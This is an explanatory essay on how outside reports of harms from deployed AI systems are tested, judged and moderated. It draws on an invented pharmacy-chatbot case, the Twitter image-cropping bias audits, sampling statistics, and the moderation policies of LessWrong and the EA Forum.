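# How findings about deployed AI harms from outside academia get vetted or dismissed

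## What an outside finding is and what it has to prove

An outside finding is a claim that a deployed AI system causes harm, made by someone who works for neither the system's developer nor a university. A deployed system is one that people already use, rather than one still being tested by its developer. Outside findings come from users who get a strange answer, journalists, campaign groups, support groups for patients or families, and independent researchers who probe products in their own time. These findings matter because some harms appear only once a system is in everyday use, and its users are the first to encounter them.

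In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected cases of this kind and asked why developers' own tests had missed the problem. One reason is that testers tend to look for the faults their own lives have taught them to expect. One product team spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial bias in an image-captioning system, and learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Another reason is that people use systems in ways developers did not plan for. Twitter stated that it had tested its image-cropping tool for bias, yet users found pictures in which the tool kept white faces and cut out Black ones. They then tested it together in public, posting evidence and counter-evidence, without needing to know how the algorithm worked.

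The line between outsiders and academics is less sharp than the definition suggests. The Twitter case began with a post by Colin Madland, a researcher who was using the site as an ordinary user. A programmer, Jacky Alciné, noticed that Google Photos had labelled Black friends as "gorillas".

Outsiders are well placed to notice a harm but have trouble proving it. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) use the term "external auditor" for anyone who evaluates a system without a contract with its maker, including journalists, civil-society groups and academics. These auditors struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation. When they publish, they risk retaliation from the company and doubts about their methods. Birhane and colleagues also found that AI audits seldom lead to concrete results such as a product recall or a new rule.

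### Four claims inside one report

In an invented case, a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. Ruth, who has chronic kidney disease, asks which painkiller to take for a bad back, and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which doctors generally tell kidney patients to avoid. She takes it for a week and ends up in hospital. Then she writes in a patients' forum, "This chatbot is putting kidney patients in hospital." Her sentence contains at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

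The smallest claim is that the chatbot gave this answer once. To prove it, Ruth needs the whole conversation with its date, because a screenshot of the last reply doesn't show what came before, such as whether she mentioned her kidneys. The company's log would probably settle the point, but only the company has it.

A bad answer may not come up again when someone repeats the question, because chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance. To find out how often it comes up, somebody has to ask the question many times, in fresh conversations, and count. If the bad answer turns up 2% of the time, ten tries will all come out clean with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and it takes about 150 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company engineer who tries five times and sees nothing has therefore learned very little. The company may also have updated the model since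 Ruth used it.

Suppose a volunteer does get the bad answer in 14 of 50 tries. That 28% rate applies to one question in one wording, and doesn't measure the prevalence of the harm, which is the share of users, conversations or decisions in which it occurs. To claim that the problem is common, someone has to know how many kidney patients ask the chatbot about painkillers and how they phrase the question. Thirty angry replies under Ruth's post can't show how common it is, because they could come from a hundred such patients or a hundred thousand. A random sample of real conversations would help a great deal, but again the company holds them.

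Ruth also has to show that the answer harmed her, which means showing that she took the drug because of it and that the drug, not her illness, put her in hospital. Some kidney patients go into hospital whether or not they use a chatbot, and the rate at which they do is the base rate. If that rate were 1% a week, about 100 of every 10,000 patients who used the chatbot would go into hospital within a week even if every answer had been perfect. Medical records and a doctor's judgement may be enough to establish what happened to Ruth, but to support the general claim in her post, someone has to compare patients who got the bad answer with similar patients who did not.

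Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and confusion starts when people treat evidence for one as evidence for another. One well-documented injury can prove harm even if nobody reproduces the answer, and a bad answer can be common without hurting anyone if nobody acts on it. Ruth's supporters may cite the 14 bad answers as though they showed how many patients are in danger. The company may reply that such answers are rare, which could be true but would not refute her own case. A report like hers usually offers a signal, which is enough evidence to justify an investigation but too little to show how common the harm is or what causes it.

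### Checking the claim or judging the person

A forum moderator, an editor or a company's safety team can vet Ruth's post, which means checking the claim by reading the full conversation, asking the question again and looking for the denominator. Or they can judge the post by a proxy, something quicker to see that they hope correlates with truth. Common proxies are a university affiliation, a scientific style of writing, a large following and press interest.

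Proxies are reasonable to use because someone with 300 reports and one afternoon cannot rerun them all, and a person whose last five reports held up has earned some attention for the sixth. But a proxy doesn't test the claim itself. A professor can misread a log, and press interest may reflect little more than how alarming a story sounds.

Both methods can fail by dismissing a true report or by accepting a false one, and a proxy can do both at once. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reports are true, and that 60 of the true reports and 180 of the 900 false ones are polished. A reader who trusts polish accepts 240 reports, three quarters of them false, and rejects 40 true ones. If the reader demands more polish, fewer false reports are accepted but more true ones are rejected. Reducing both errors at once requires a better test, which usually means examining the claim.

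Wrongly dismissing a report harms different people than wrongly accepting one. Dismissing a true report leaves users exposed to the fault, and the person who reported it may not report again. Accepting a false one damages a developer's reputation, takes engineers away from real faults and makes the next person with a true report harder to believe.

### Four accounts of who is believed

Three sociologists and a philosopher worked out much of the vocabulary for this problem, on cases that had nothing to do with AI.

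Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, coined the term boundary-work for the way scientists credit science with selected qualities to exclude a rival activity as "non-science". The qualities change with the rival. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist, presented science as empirical when contrasting it with religion and as theoretical when contrasting it with engineering. Scientists draw such lines to expand into fields that others claim, to escape blame for what others do with their results, and to keep authority for themselves. Labels such as "pseudo" and "amateur" appear when they are protecting that authority. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists and their allies shut out George Combe, a champion of phrenology, who claimed that the bumps on a skull reveal character. The philosopher William Hamilton vetted one of Combe's claims, that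 the cerebellum is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. He also used reputation as a proxy, challenging Combe to produce one practical anatomist who would stake his own on phrenology. Combe lost the contest, though physiological psychology later absorbed some phrenological ideas without admitting him. Gieryn later argued, in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, that the decisive contests take place outside the laboratory, in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms. If Gieryn is right, experts will most readily call an outside finding "amateur" when it threatens their authority. Their use of the label does not settle whether the finding is true, and Combe was in fact wrong about skulls and character.

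Brown (1992), in *Popular Epidemiology and Toxic Waste Contamination*, used the term "popular epidemiology" for the way residents detect a hazard in their own community and press for a remedy. His main case was Woburn, Massachusetts, where Anne Anderson, whose son Jimmy had leukaemia, went door to door collecting other cases and came to suspect the water. In 1975 state officials told her that they could not test it at an individual's request. Four years later the state found industrial solvents in two town wells and shut them. A state study then confirmed 12 cases of childhood leukaemia where 5.3 were expected, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Lessons from Woburn*, but it did not tie them to the wells. Two Harvard biostatisticians planned a further study with Anderson and other volunteers, who helped gather the data by telephone, as the Harvard School of Public Health recounts. The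 resulting paper, *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn* (Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen, 1986), reported a statistical association between access to the well water and childhood leukaemia. Brian MacMahon, a Harvard epidemiologist, objected to how the study measured exposure. One of its two measures counted a child as exposed simply for living in an area that the wells served in some year when they were pumping. Sixteen years later *A case control study of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* (Costas, Knorr and Condon, 2002) linked the disease more closely to the water that mothers drank during pregnancy. The excess of cases was on record early, but the argument about its cause went on for two decades. Brown attributes such disputes to lay people and professionals disagreeing over what counts as good data and how much statistical significance a claim needs.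 If he is right, residents can expect little belief until they have professional allies and data in a form that professionals accept.

AIDS activists in the United States went further and became experts themselves. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, identified four tactics that won them credibility with medical researchers. They learned the language of the field. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for fellow activists. They established themselves as the voice of patients, whose cooperation the researchers needed for clinical trials. They combined moral and methodological arguments, saying that opening trials to women and drug users was both fairer and better science. And they took sides in existing disputes among researchers, such as whether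 a trial should use a uniform group of patients or the mixed group that doctors treat. A virologist recalled that Harrington's first lecture contained errors for which he would have "punished a medical student", and went on to call Harrington an important contributor. Activists eventually sat as voting members on the government committees that oversaw AIDS drug research. On this account, outsiders are believed when they become fluent in the field's language and insiders need something from them. Fluency takes time and schooling, however, and the leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. The movement split into what one analyst called "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists.

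Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, argues that a speaker suffers testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give them too little credibility. The central case is prejudice about social identity, such as race or sex. Fricker's example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves a Black defendant despite the evidence. Fricker accepts that hearers need stereotypes of some kind to judge strangers quickly, and does not count an honest mistake about someone's expertise as an injustice. Fricker calls some injustices incidental, as when a journal's referees mark down papers because they are prejudiced against a research method. Others are systematic, because the same prejudice affects a person in work, law and politics. Later philosophers, including Luzzi, have argued for widening the category. Fricker's account would lead us to expect that two people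 who report outside findings with identical logs will be given different credibility, and that the gap will be widest for people who already face prejudice elsewhere. Distrust of everyone without a university post would be more like the referees' prejudice, affecting fewer parts of a person's life, but it could still cause reviewers to dismiss a true report. Fricker also describes the opposite distortion, credibility excess, which helps explain how a false report from a well-spoken source is accepted.

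A finding usually starts with the finder's own tests. The finder may then post it on a forum, write it up for a preprint server (a site that carries research papers before peer review) or report it to the company, which may respond publicly. Journalists may cover it, other analysts may reanalyze the data, and it may end up in an incident database, a regulator's file or a courtroom. Few findings go through every stage, and the order varies. A lawsuit can come before any careful test, and reports of chatbot-linked delusions went from Reddit threads to clinical research. People at one stage also tend to rely on the verdict from an earlier one. An editor may trust a claim because it has appeared as a preprint, and a regulator may trust it because it has appeared in a newspaper, even if nobody has repeated the original test.

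## From a strange output to evidence: how users and independent researchers test a system

Many outside findings begin by accident, when someone using a system for an ordinary purpose sees it do something odd. Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday auditing" for users discussing and testing such behaviour during normal use. From 15 cases, four of which they studied closely, they identified four stages. Someone notices the behaviour, tells other people, and then guesses at the cause and tests the guess, often with their help. In the last stage, someone fixes the problem. Real audits skip or repeat stages, and many never reach the last one.

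The second stage depends partly on whether users can reach each other. From 2011, small businesses began to suspect that the review site Yelp hid their good reviews when they refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's own forum, where other people offered different explanations, such as that the filter was more likely to hide reviews from people with no profile picture and few friends. Nearly 700 lawsuits followed, and none succeeded, for lack of scientific evidence. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question found that the site turned their answers into a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could confirm this by filling in the form, but guests could talk to each other only through their hotel reviews, and the matter got little publicity. The Yelp claim became famous instead, although nobody had proved it. Booking.com later lowered its minimum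 score to 1, and Shen and colleagues think the guests' complaints probably contributed.

How much testing a claim needs depends on the harm alleged. When Google Photos labelled Black people as "gorillas", one picture was enough evidence because users thought the app should never do that. But when Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, searched for her own name and saw an advertisement about arrest records, it could have been chance. She therefore searched for many names and compared the results for Black-sounding names with the rest.

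A fix can also be partial. Google announced in 2020 that it had stopped its translation tool from assigning stereotyped genders to professions, but in 2021 users found the same fault in other languages.

### The Twitter cropping case

On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland was posting on Twitter about Zoom, a video-call service that had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Madland, who is white, posted a picture showing both of them, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland. When Madland swapped the two halves of the picture and posted it again, the preview still showed the white face. Shen and colleagues suggest that thinking about one biased system had prepared Madland to notice another.

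Over the weekend thousands of users joined in. One put photographs of the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a very tall image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the tool was picking out McConnell's red tie, so the user swapped the ties, and McConnell appeared again. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer told them the tool didn't use face recognition.

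Swapping positions and ties was good practice because each swap ruled out one explanation, but these tests used only two photographs of two men. The tool used a model of "saliency", trained on records of where people look in pictures. It scored each point in the image and centred the crop on the highest score. The same image would therefore produce the same crop every time, so reposting it would add no evidence. A face that scored slightly lower than another was also cropped out as completely as one that scored much lower. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, call this effect "argmax bias". To find out whether the tool favoured white people in general, somebody had to test many different faces.

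Vinay Prabhu, a researcher on algorithmic bias, tested the tool that weekend with 92 pictures from a set of standardised portraits. It chose the Black face in 52 of them and the white face in 40. Those figures are compatible with a true rate for white faces from about 34% to 54%, so they could not show a preference in either direction. Gizmodo contrasted the result with "the sheer volume of evidence to the contrary" from informal tests. That volume was a poor guide to the tool's behaviour, because people are more likely to post a startling crop than a dull one. The informal tests didn't all agree, either. The Next Web reproduced a post by Jeremy Merrill, who had tried four politicians and not found the pattern. Prabhu had doubts about continuing the study, and told VentureBeat that some people were already using the 40:52 split as proof that the tool wasn't racist.

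NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020) reports that Twitter first replied that its own testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias but that it had more analysis to do. Twitter described that testing on 1 October, in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), and called its failure to publish the method earlier "an oversight". Its staff had joined two faces in random order, recorded which one had the highest score, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If the tool had chosen white faces 54% of the time, a test of that size would have detected the preference only about one time in five. Twitter could therefore have honestly reported that it found no bias and still given users very little information about whether the tool was biased.

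The larger study came out in May 2021. Yee and colleagues, who worked for Twitter, collected photographs of celebrities whose gender and ethnic group were recorded, and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairs of groups, they picked one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and noted which face the tool chose. They did this 10,000 times per pair, which cut the margin of error to about 1 point. That margin accounts only for chance in which photographs were picked. One group had just 213 photographs, and drawing from them thousands of times doesn't make them more typical of what people post.

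Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the results as distances from parity, where each face has a 50% chance of being chosen. The distance was 8% in favour of women over men, so the tool chose the woman in about 58 of every 100 mixed pairs. It was 4% in favour of white people over Black people, so the tool chose the white person in about 54 of every 100. The racial gap was wider among women, at 7%, than among men, at 2%.

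The study confirmed the users' main claim, that the tool favoured white faces, but found the preference much weaker than the viral pictures implied. The tool chose almost evenly between a white man and a Black man, the pairing in the most famous test. Users had also reported that the tool favoured men over women, but the study found the reverse. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) nevertheless reported that Twitter's team had found clear evidence of the biases users had flagged, and listed the preference for women among them.

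Another complaint was that the tool cropped women's pictures to their bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of each gender and found that at most three in each group were cropped away from the head. Those crops focused on details such as the number on a sports shirt, for both men and women.

Prabhu returned to the question with Whaley and Birhane. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* tested the kind of picture that had prompted the complaint, full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events in front of walls of company logos. The tool cropped to the body in 138 of 336 pictures (41%), and the rate ranged from 19% in one album to 79% in another. It often selected the logos, which happened to be level with the women's bodies. The users had therefore been right about what the tool did to such pictures, but Yee and colleagues had reason to doubt that it was responding to the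 bodies themselves.

The same audit recreated the tall, narrow format of the McConnell and Obama picture, using 500 random pairs of faces for each comparison. The tool chose the white man over the Black man 294 times (59%) and the white woman over the Black woman 409 times (82%). These gaps are far larger than those in Twitter's study. Yee and colleagues had also found that the result for race depended on the set-up. When they scored each photograph separately instead of joining the two, the tool switched to favouring Black men over white men. Prabhu and colleagues warned that a small change in lighting, background or proportions could transform the figures, and that anyone could exploit this to reach the conclusion they wanted. Each percentage therefore applies to only one kind of picture. For the kind that users were posting in September 2020, the results support their suspicion more strongly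 than the company's averages suggest.

Twitter began removing the automatic crop rather than trying to repair the model. Yee and colleagues argued that even equal crop rates would leave people with no say in how their pictures appeared, and recommended dropping the automatic crop where possible. In March 2021 the company began testing full-size previews for photographs of standard shape on its phone apps, and in May it released them to all users of those apps. According to Tech Brew, the website had still not made the change that September.

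### When companies ask users to look

Twitter then invited outsiders to find what its own team had missed. It shared the model and cropping code again and ran what Twitter (2021) called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty, modelled on the rewards software companies pay for reports of security holes. The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021, with five prizes of between $500 and $3,500. Tech Brew reported that Twitter had eight entries a few hours before the deadline and about four times as many the next morning, with less than 48 hours to grade them. Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize for showing that the tool favoured young, slim and light-skinned faces. Other winners found that it seldom selected people in wheelchairs and that it favoured English text over Arabic script in memes.

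Judging these entries was harder than judging security reports. Yee told Tech Brew that a hacker either can or can't break into something, whereas people disagree about what counts as harm. Entries got extra points for the number of people a fault might affect. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, objected that this would steer entrants away from harms to small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harms.

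Companies that more routinely collect users' reports have the same trouble. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had all tried involving users in their tests. The practitioners wanted to learn how users experienced a fault and to find problems their own teams had overlooked. They also wanted evidence to show colleagues, because complaints from real users helped them argue for fairness work inside the company.

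The practitioners struggled to recruit people with the relevant background and to guide them without passing on the team's own blind spots. Many wanted a numerical result, but the obvious one, a majority vote, can hide the problem. If 95 of 100 testers see nothing wrong with an answer and the five who object are the only members of the group it insults, the answer passes easily. Practitioners also described fears of bad publicity, privacy and legal worries, and profit motives that worked against protecting marginalised groups. These obstacles could keep a team from acting on a sound report. The study covered only 12 people, all already inclined to involve users, so it can show that the obstacles exist but not how often they stop a report.

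Later research has looked at how users search for problems when asked to. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 11 people look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. They tended to start with one suspicious result and change the wording a little at a time. One participant asked for "An African man and his car", then set the scene in the United States and then in Africa to see whether the car changed. People noticed more when they tested places they had lived in or hobbies they knew well, but most didn't think to draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to.

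The WeAudit tool builds on those habits. It shows the results of two descriptions side by side. Users write up what they find in a set form, and other users can discuss and verify each report. The researchers gave the tool to 45 people for three weeks and showed their reports to practitioners who work on such systems. The practitioners found the reports useful and could imagine adding the tool to their own work. This is encouraging, but it is a weaker result than a company fixing a fault because of a report.

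### Ways of testing and their weak points

People without access to a company's code can test its system in a few ways, each suited to a different claim. The simplest is to repeat one prompt and count the bad answers, which gives a failure rate for that wording only.

Paired testing is better for claims of unequal treatment. The tester prepares two inputs that differ in one trait, such as the name on a job application, and compares the results over many pairs. Changing only that trait is difficult, because a first name can suggest age and class as well as race. In the Twitter study, lighter faces also had more contrast with the background, since most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds. Yee and colleagues offered this as a possible cause of the racial gap but said they hadn't proved it.

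Testers who need thousands of results can write a program to send the queries and save the replies, a method known as scraping. Hannák and colleagues, in a study that Shen and colleagues describe, combined scraping with paid human testers to find out whether shopping sites showed different people different prices. A program has no shopping history or social connections, so it may not get the same results as a real customer. Some researchers address this by creating fake accounts with invented habits, but their results then depend on how realistic those habits are. A site can also block the program or change its pages during the test.

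In data donation, researchers ask real users for their records instead of relying on simulated ones. Robertson and colleagues, for example, used a survey and a browser extension to collect what people saw in their Google results. Donated records show the system in normal use, which scripted tests cannot do. But donors are volunteers, and people who already suspect a problem may be the most eager to take part. Private chatbot conversations are also more sensitive than search results, so people with the most serious cases may be especially reluctant to share their records.

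A saved chat log is usually the best evidence of what happened to one person. It may show, for example, that a conversation went wrong gradually over many hours. It is weak evidence about anyone else, because people save the conversations that upset them rather than the ordinary ones. Even a log of every message may leave out the developer's hidden instructions or details the chatbot stored from earlier conversations, so a second tester who sends the same messages can get a different answer.

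### How many tries are enough

Suppose a second volunteer rewords the question from Ruth, the invented kidney patient whose pharmacy chatbot recommended ibuprofen, and gets the bad answer in 14 of 100 tries. The best estimate of the failure rate is 14%, but another hundred tries would probably give a slightly different count. A 95% interval expresses that uncertainty. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

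One common version, the Wilson interval, keeps every possible rate p that satisfies

|0.14 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100).

The interval runs from about 8.5% to 22%. The volunteer can fairly say that the answer is not a fluke, but not that it appears exactly one time in seven. More tries would narrow the range, but slowly. For example, 56 failures in 400 tries is also 14%, with an interval of about 11% to 18%. The interval accounts only for chance, not for a badly chosen prompt or a change of model halfway through the test.

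A test that finds no failures needs the same care. If the chatbot failed 3% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 tries would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can rule out rates much above 3%, but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n tries without a failure is 3 divided by n. A 3% failure rate would still mean 30,000 bad answers if patients asked the question a million times.

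Small differences between groups take even more work to detect. In January 2021, before Twitter had begun to try out full-size previews, three students at Bern University of Applied Sciences repeated the Twitter test. Hug, Hunziker and Scheuner, in *Twitter apparently fixed their picture cropping*, tested 30 pairs of faces. The tool chose the lighter face in 14 pairs and the darker in 14, and gave inconsistent results in two. A tool with no preference would split 28 pairs evenly about 15% of the time, and one that chose the lighter face 54% of the time would do so about 14% of the time, so the result barely helps to distinguish them. The students wrote that they needed more data, but they announced an apparent fix in their headline. They would have needed about 1,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 54% preference.

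Users are likely to encounter a rare harm before testers do, even if the developer tested honestly and no user is looking for it, because users have far more conversations with the system. Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous once in every 100,000 conversations. A developer who runs 1,000 realistic test conversations before release has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about 300,000 to have a 95% chance. After release, 100 million conversations would produce about 1,000 cases.

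Users who report a harmful output can't tell how common it is. Each sees one conversation, and together they see only the cases that people choose to post. If the harm affects 1,000 users and one in 50 posts about it, there will be 20 posts. If it affects 10,000 users and one in 500 posts, there will also be 20. To distinguish the two, someone would have to count the cases in all the conversations or in a random sample of them.

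The first user who reports a fault can tell testers where to look. A fault that appears once in 100,000 ordinary conversations may appear in 14 of 100 when testers know which question triggers it. At that rate, a volunteer can study it in an evening if the original report is detailed enough to follow.

### A record that others can repeat

The table shows what such a record needs, with entries from the invented pharmacy case.

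| What to record | Example | Why the next tester needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The pharmacy's chatbot; the site names no underlying model | Two products can look alike and run on different systems |
| Version | None shown; a screenshot of the "about" page | A company can update a model without changing its name |
| Access route | Public website, phone browser, not logged in | An app may add instructions that a developer's connection lacks |
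| Date | 4 March, 7 pm to 10 pm | It helps to place the test before or after an update |
| Full conversation | All 100 chats, with every message and any attached file | An earlier message can change a later answer |
| Settings | Defaults; new chat each time; memory off | Stored details, or a setting for randomness, can alter the result |
| Number of tries | 100, fixed in advance; 14 bad answers, 86 acceptable | Without the acceptable answers there is no rate |

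Testers and companies often argue over access routes and settings, so it helps to record both before anyone objects. Testers should also set the number of tries in advance, because someone who stops right after a run of bad answers will report too high a rate of them. If the input is a picture, the record should include the original file. The McConnell and Obama image was 583 pixels wide and 3,000 high, and Prabhu and colleagues copied those dimensions to keep its unusual format.

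Their audit also benefited because Twitter had published its code with the 2021 study. They ran the company's cropping procedure on photographs its staff hadn't tried, and so found the body crops that had barely appeared in a sample of 100 pictures of each gender.

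## Forum moderation: which reports get read

Many people who find AI harms post first on a forum, where a moderator may decide in a few minutes whether anyone else will see even a carefully documented report. Moderators seldom have time to repeat the tests, so they mostly judge a report by how it reads and whether it resembles posts they have rejected.

### A first post on LessWrong

LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and many people who work on AI safety read it. Staff review posts and comments from new users before they appear. In 2023 the staff began publishing rejected submissions, usually with a reason, as they announced in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. Until then, they could let weak posts through for users to vote down, but this wasted many readers' time and left the posts in search results. They could also block posts in private, but then nobody could catch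 their mistakes, and they often disagreed among themselves. An author who disputes a rejection can now message the staff or raise it in a public thread, and any reader can search the list for good posts the staff missed.

The announcement lists some of the standard reasons for rejecting a post. Moderators may turn one down because it ignores earlier discussion, covers AI at a beginner's level, takes too long to reach its point or is poorly reasoned. The last reason concerns the argument, but none of those listed is that someone checked the evidence and found it false. In the comments, one moderator opposed accepting fiction from newcomers because a few paragraphs weren't enough to judge it and there was no time to read the rest. A report with a hundred chat logs attached presents much the same problem. It would help to put the claim and the strongest evidence in the first paragraph or two,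 as the staff recommend.

A snapshot of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* from the summer of 2025 shows ten rejected posts. Seven broke the rule against AI-written or heavily AI-assisted work, and the staff rejected an eighth as "not obviously not Language Model". They marked the other two as difficult to evaluate. Most of the posts offered a grand theory or a new framework, such as a model of time with three dimensions. The rejected comments were more varied. In one, someone described teaching a course on AI safety at Princeton and offered to share the materials. The log lists no reason for rejecting it. There may have been a good one, but the rejection looks like a mistake, and outsiders can see it only because the log is public.

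Users who pass the first review may still face limits on how often they can post. LessWrong limits some users this way, and so does the EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Cheng explained in *All of Sarah Cheng 🔸's Comments + Replies* that the EA Forum's limits mainly affect people with low karma, a score based on other users' votes, or people whose latest posts many users have voted down. Another user, Jason, worried that this would come close to banning people with unpopular views. Some votes count for more than others, so a determined minority can outweigh a larger number who found a post useful. Jason suggested that about two thirds of the votes should be negative before anyone infers that the community objects to a person's posts.

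### Who stands behind the words

In 2025 LessWrong barred newcomers from using any AI-written text in a first post. Established users could include some if they spent at least a minute on every 50 words, verified all the information and avoided a chatbot's usual style. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which announced new rules in 2026, the style restriction amounted to a ban on AI text. Moderators had enforced it fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against everyone else.

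The 2026 rules apply to both groups. Authors must put text that an AI wrote or substantially edited in a marked block that names the model. They may still use AI for research, light editing and code. The site also runs posts through a program that estimates whether an AI wrote them, and automatically rejects any that score above a threshold. The moderators announced that they would lower it.

The moderators' main argument is that a post is testimony. Readers want to know what its author believes and why, so that they can ask questions and hold the author to the answers. The moderators drew on the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), which argues that AI text has no such beliefs or reasoning behind it. Their own argument makes no assumption about what goes on inside a chatbot. Something other than the author produced the words, and an author asked to defend a sentence may find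 on rereading that they don't believe it.

This argument is strong for reports of harm. When Ruth, the hypothetical kidney patient, writes that she took ibuprofen because the chatbot recommended it, her statement is evidence. If an AI edited her account and added that she had told the chatbot about her kidneys, it would have made up the fact in dispute.

Several users objected. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, dictates a draft, has an AI turn it into prose that matches samples of earlier work, and edits the result. Nanda complained that the rule would require an off-putting label on several widely read posts, and proposed that authors vouch for the content instead. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the detector had scored them at zero. But they didn't trust authors in general to judge whether they stood behind AI text, because even experienced users got this wrong. They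 were willing to give permission case by case, which will be easier to get for authors they already know than for strangers.

Another user cared less about AI-written prose than about AI-supplied facts, which the rules allow. An AI-text detector can't catch errors in those facts if a person wrote the sentences. LessWrong's staff had promoted a post on solar storms whose author had used AI in the research. A reader showed it to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". A moderator who had dismissed earlier criticism of the post as baseless saw the expert's verdict and conceded that the post contained more errors than was acceptable, but still thought its main point held.

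The rules are also awkward for reports about chatbots, because the best evidence of what a chatbot did is the text it wrote. Under the 2026 rules, a chat log belongs in a marked block, but moderators are unlikely to approve a newcomer's post that is mostly such blocks. Ruth would do best to describe what happened in her own words and link to the full conversation.

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (Mills, 2025), a guide for people whose posts LessWrong had rejected, advised them to write without AI help even if their English was poor. Mills thought broken English now put readers off less than a chatbot's style. The advice is probably sound for getting a post read, but it is harder to follow for people writing in a second language than for native speakers with the same evidence.

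### Labels and bans elsewhere

The EA Forum leaves more of the decision to readers. It used to ask authors to disclose AI writing, but some disclosed it unnecessarily, and others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially. Since 3 July 2026 the forum has run each post through Pangram, a commercial detector, and labelled it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or left it unlabelled. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can check the result while drafting and ask a moderator to change it.

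A detector's mistake harms an author less on the EA Forum than on LessWrong because the post still appears, though a label may drive some readers away. This leniency leaves readers with more posts to sort through. One daily reader complained of sifting through 15 to 20 posts a day, many of them by newcomers and apparently written entirely by AI. This reader wanted stricter rules for the newcomers' sake, because the AI posts were drowning out the rest.

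Reddit has thousands of communities, and volunteers moderate each one under its own rules. On r/AskHistorians, where two million members can ask historians questions, people were posting five to ten ChatGPT texts a day soon after the chatbot's launch, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Moderators Brace for a ChatGPT Spam Apocalypse*. The number rose further before tapering off.

Small forums have fewer people to do the screening. Kyle Kingsbury, a programmer who screens applications to a small forum, suspected that a marketing campaign was using AI to write plausible applications. Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes Kingsbury's worry that a wrong decision "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community".

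### What happens when unsound posts triple

Few moderators publish figures on how much they reject, but the LessWrong moderator Raemon has given some in *Raemon's Shortform*, a running series of notes. In July 2025 Raemon estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day were announcing that they had discovered some emergent process while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table suggested that the average was nearer 8, compared with less than one in earlier periods. Eight months later Raemon remembered the number as 15 to 20, so even someone who reads such posts daily can apparently overestimate their number by a factor of two.

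Raemon also reported about 30 new users to process on a typical morning, and fairly often 60. The staff seemed to reject more than half of them, and probably more than three quarters, for low-quality AI writing. At five minutes each, reviewing 30 new users takes two and a half hours. These figures can't show how often the staff are wrong, because a rejected post counts the same whether it was sound or bad.

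An invented example shows why the number of bad posts matters even if moderators are good at their job. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 first posts, of which 20 are sound, meaning that their evidence supports what they claim. The moderators pass 80% of the sound posts and only 5% of the unsound ones, so they publish 16 sound posts and 49 unsound ones. The sound share of what they publish is

16 / (16 + 49) ≈ 25%.

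If chatbots make posts easier to write and the number of unsound ones triples to 2,940, moderators who are as accurate as before will publish 147 unsound posts alongside the same 16 sound ones. The share of published posts that are sound then falls from about one in four to one in ten, and readers may stop opening newcomers' posts.

Suppose the moderators become stricter and reject anything that looks like AI writing or has an unfamiliar structure, so that they now pass 1% of unsound posts but only 50% of sound ones.

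| | Unsound posts received | Sound posts published | Unsound posts published | Sound share | Sound posts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 980 | 16 | 49 | 25% | 4 |
| Unsound posts triple | 2,940 | 16 | 147 | 10% | 4 |
| Stricter filter | 2,940 | 10 | 29 | 26% | 10 |

Readers get roughly the same forum as before, but the moderators now reject half of the newcomers whose posts are sound. Readers never see those ten posts, so they have little reason to complain about the filter. The moderators could avoid this trade-off by examining each post more closely, but they have almost three times as many posts to read and, if they work the same hours, about a third of the time for each.

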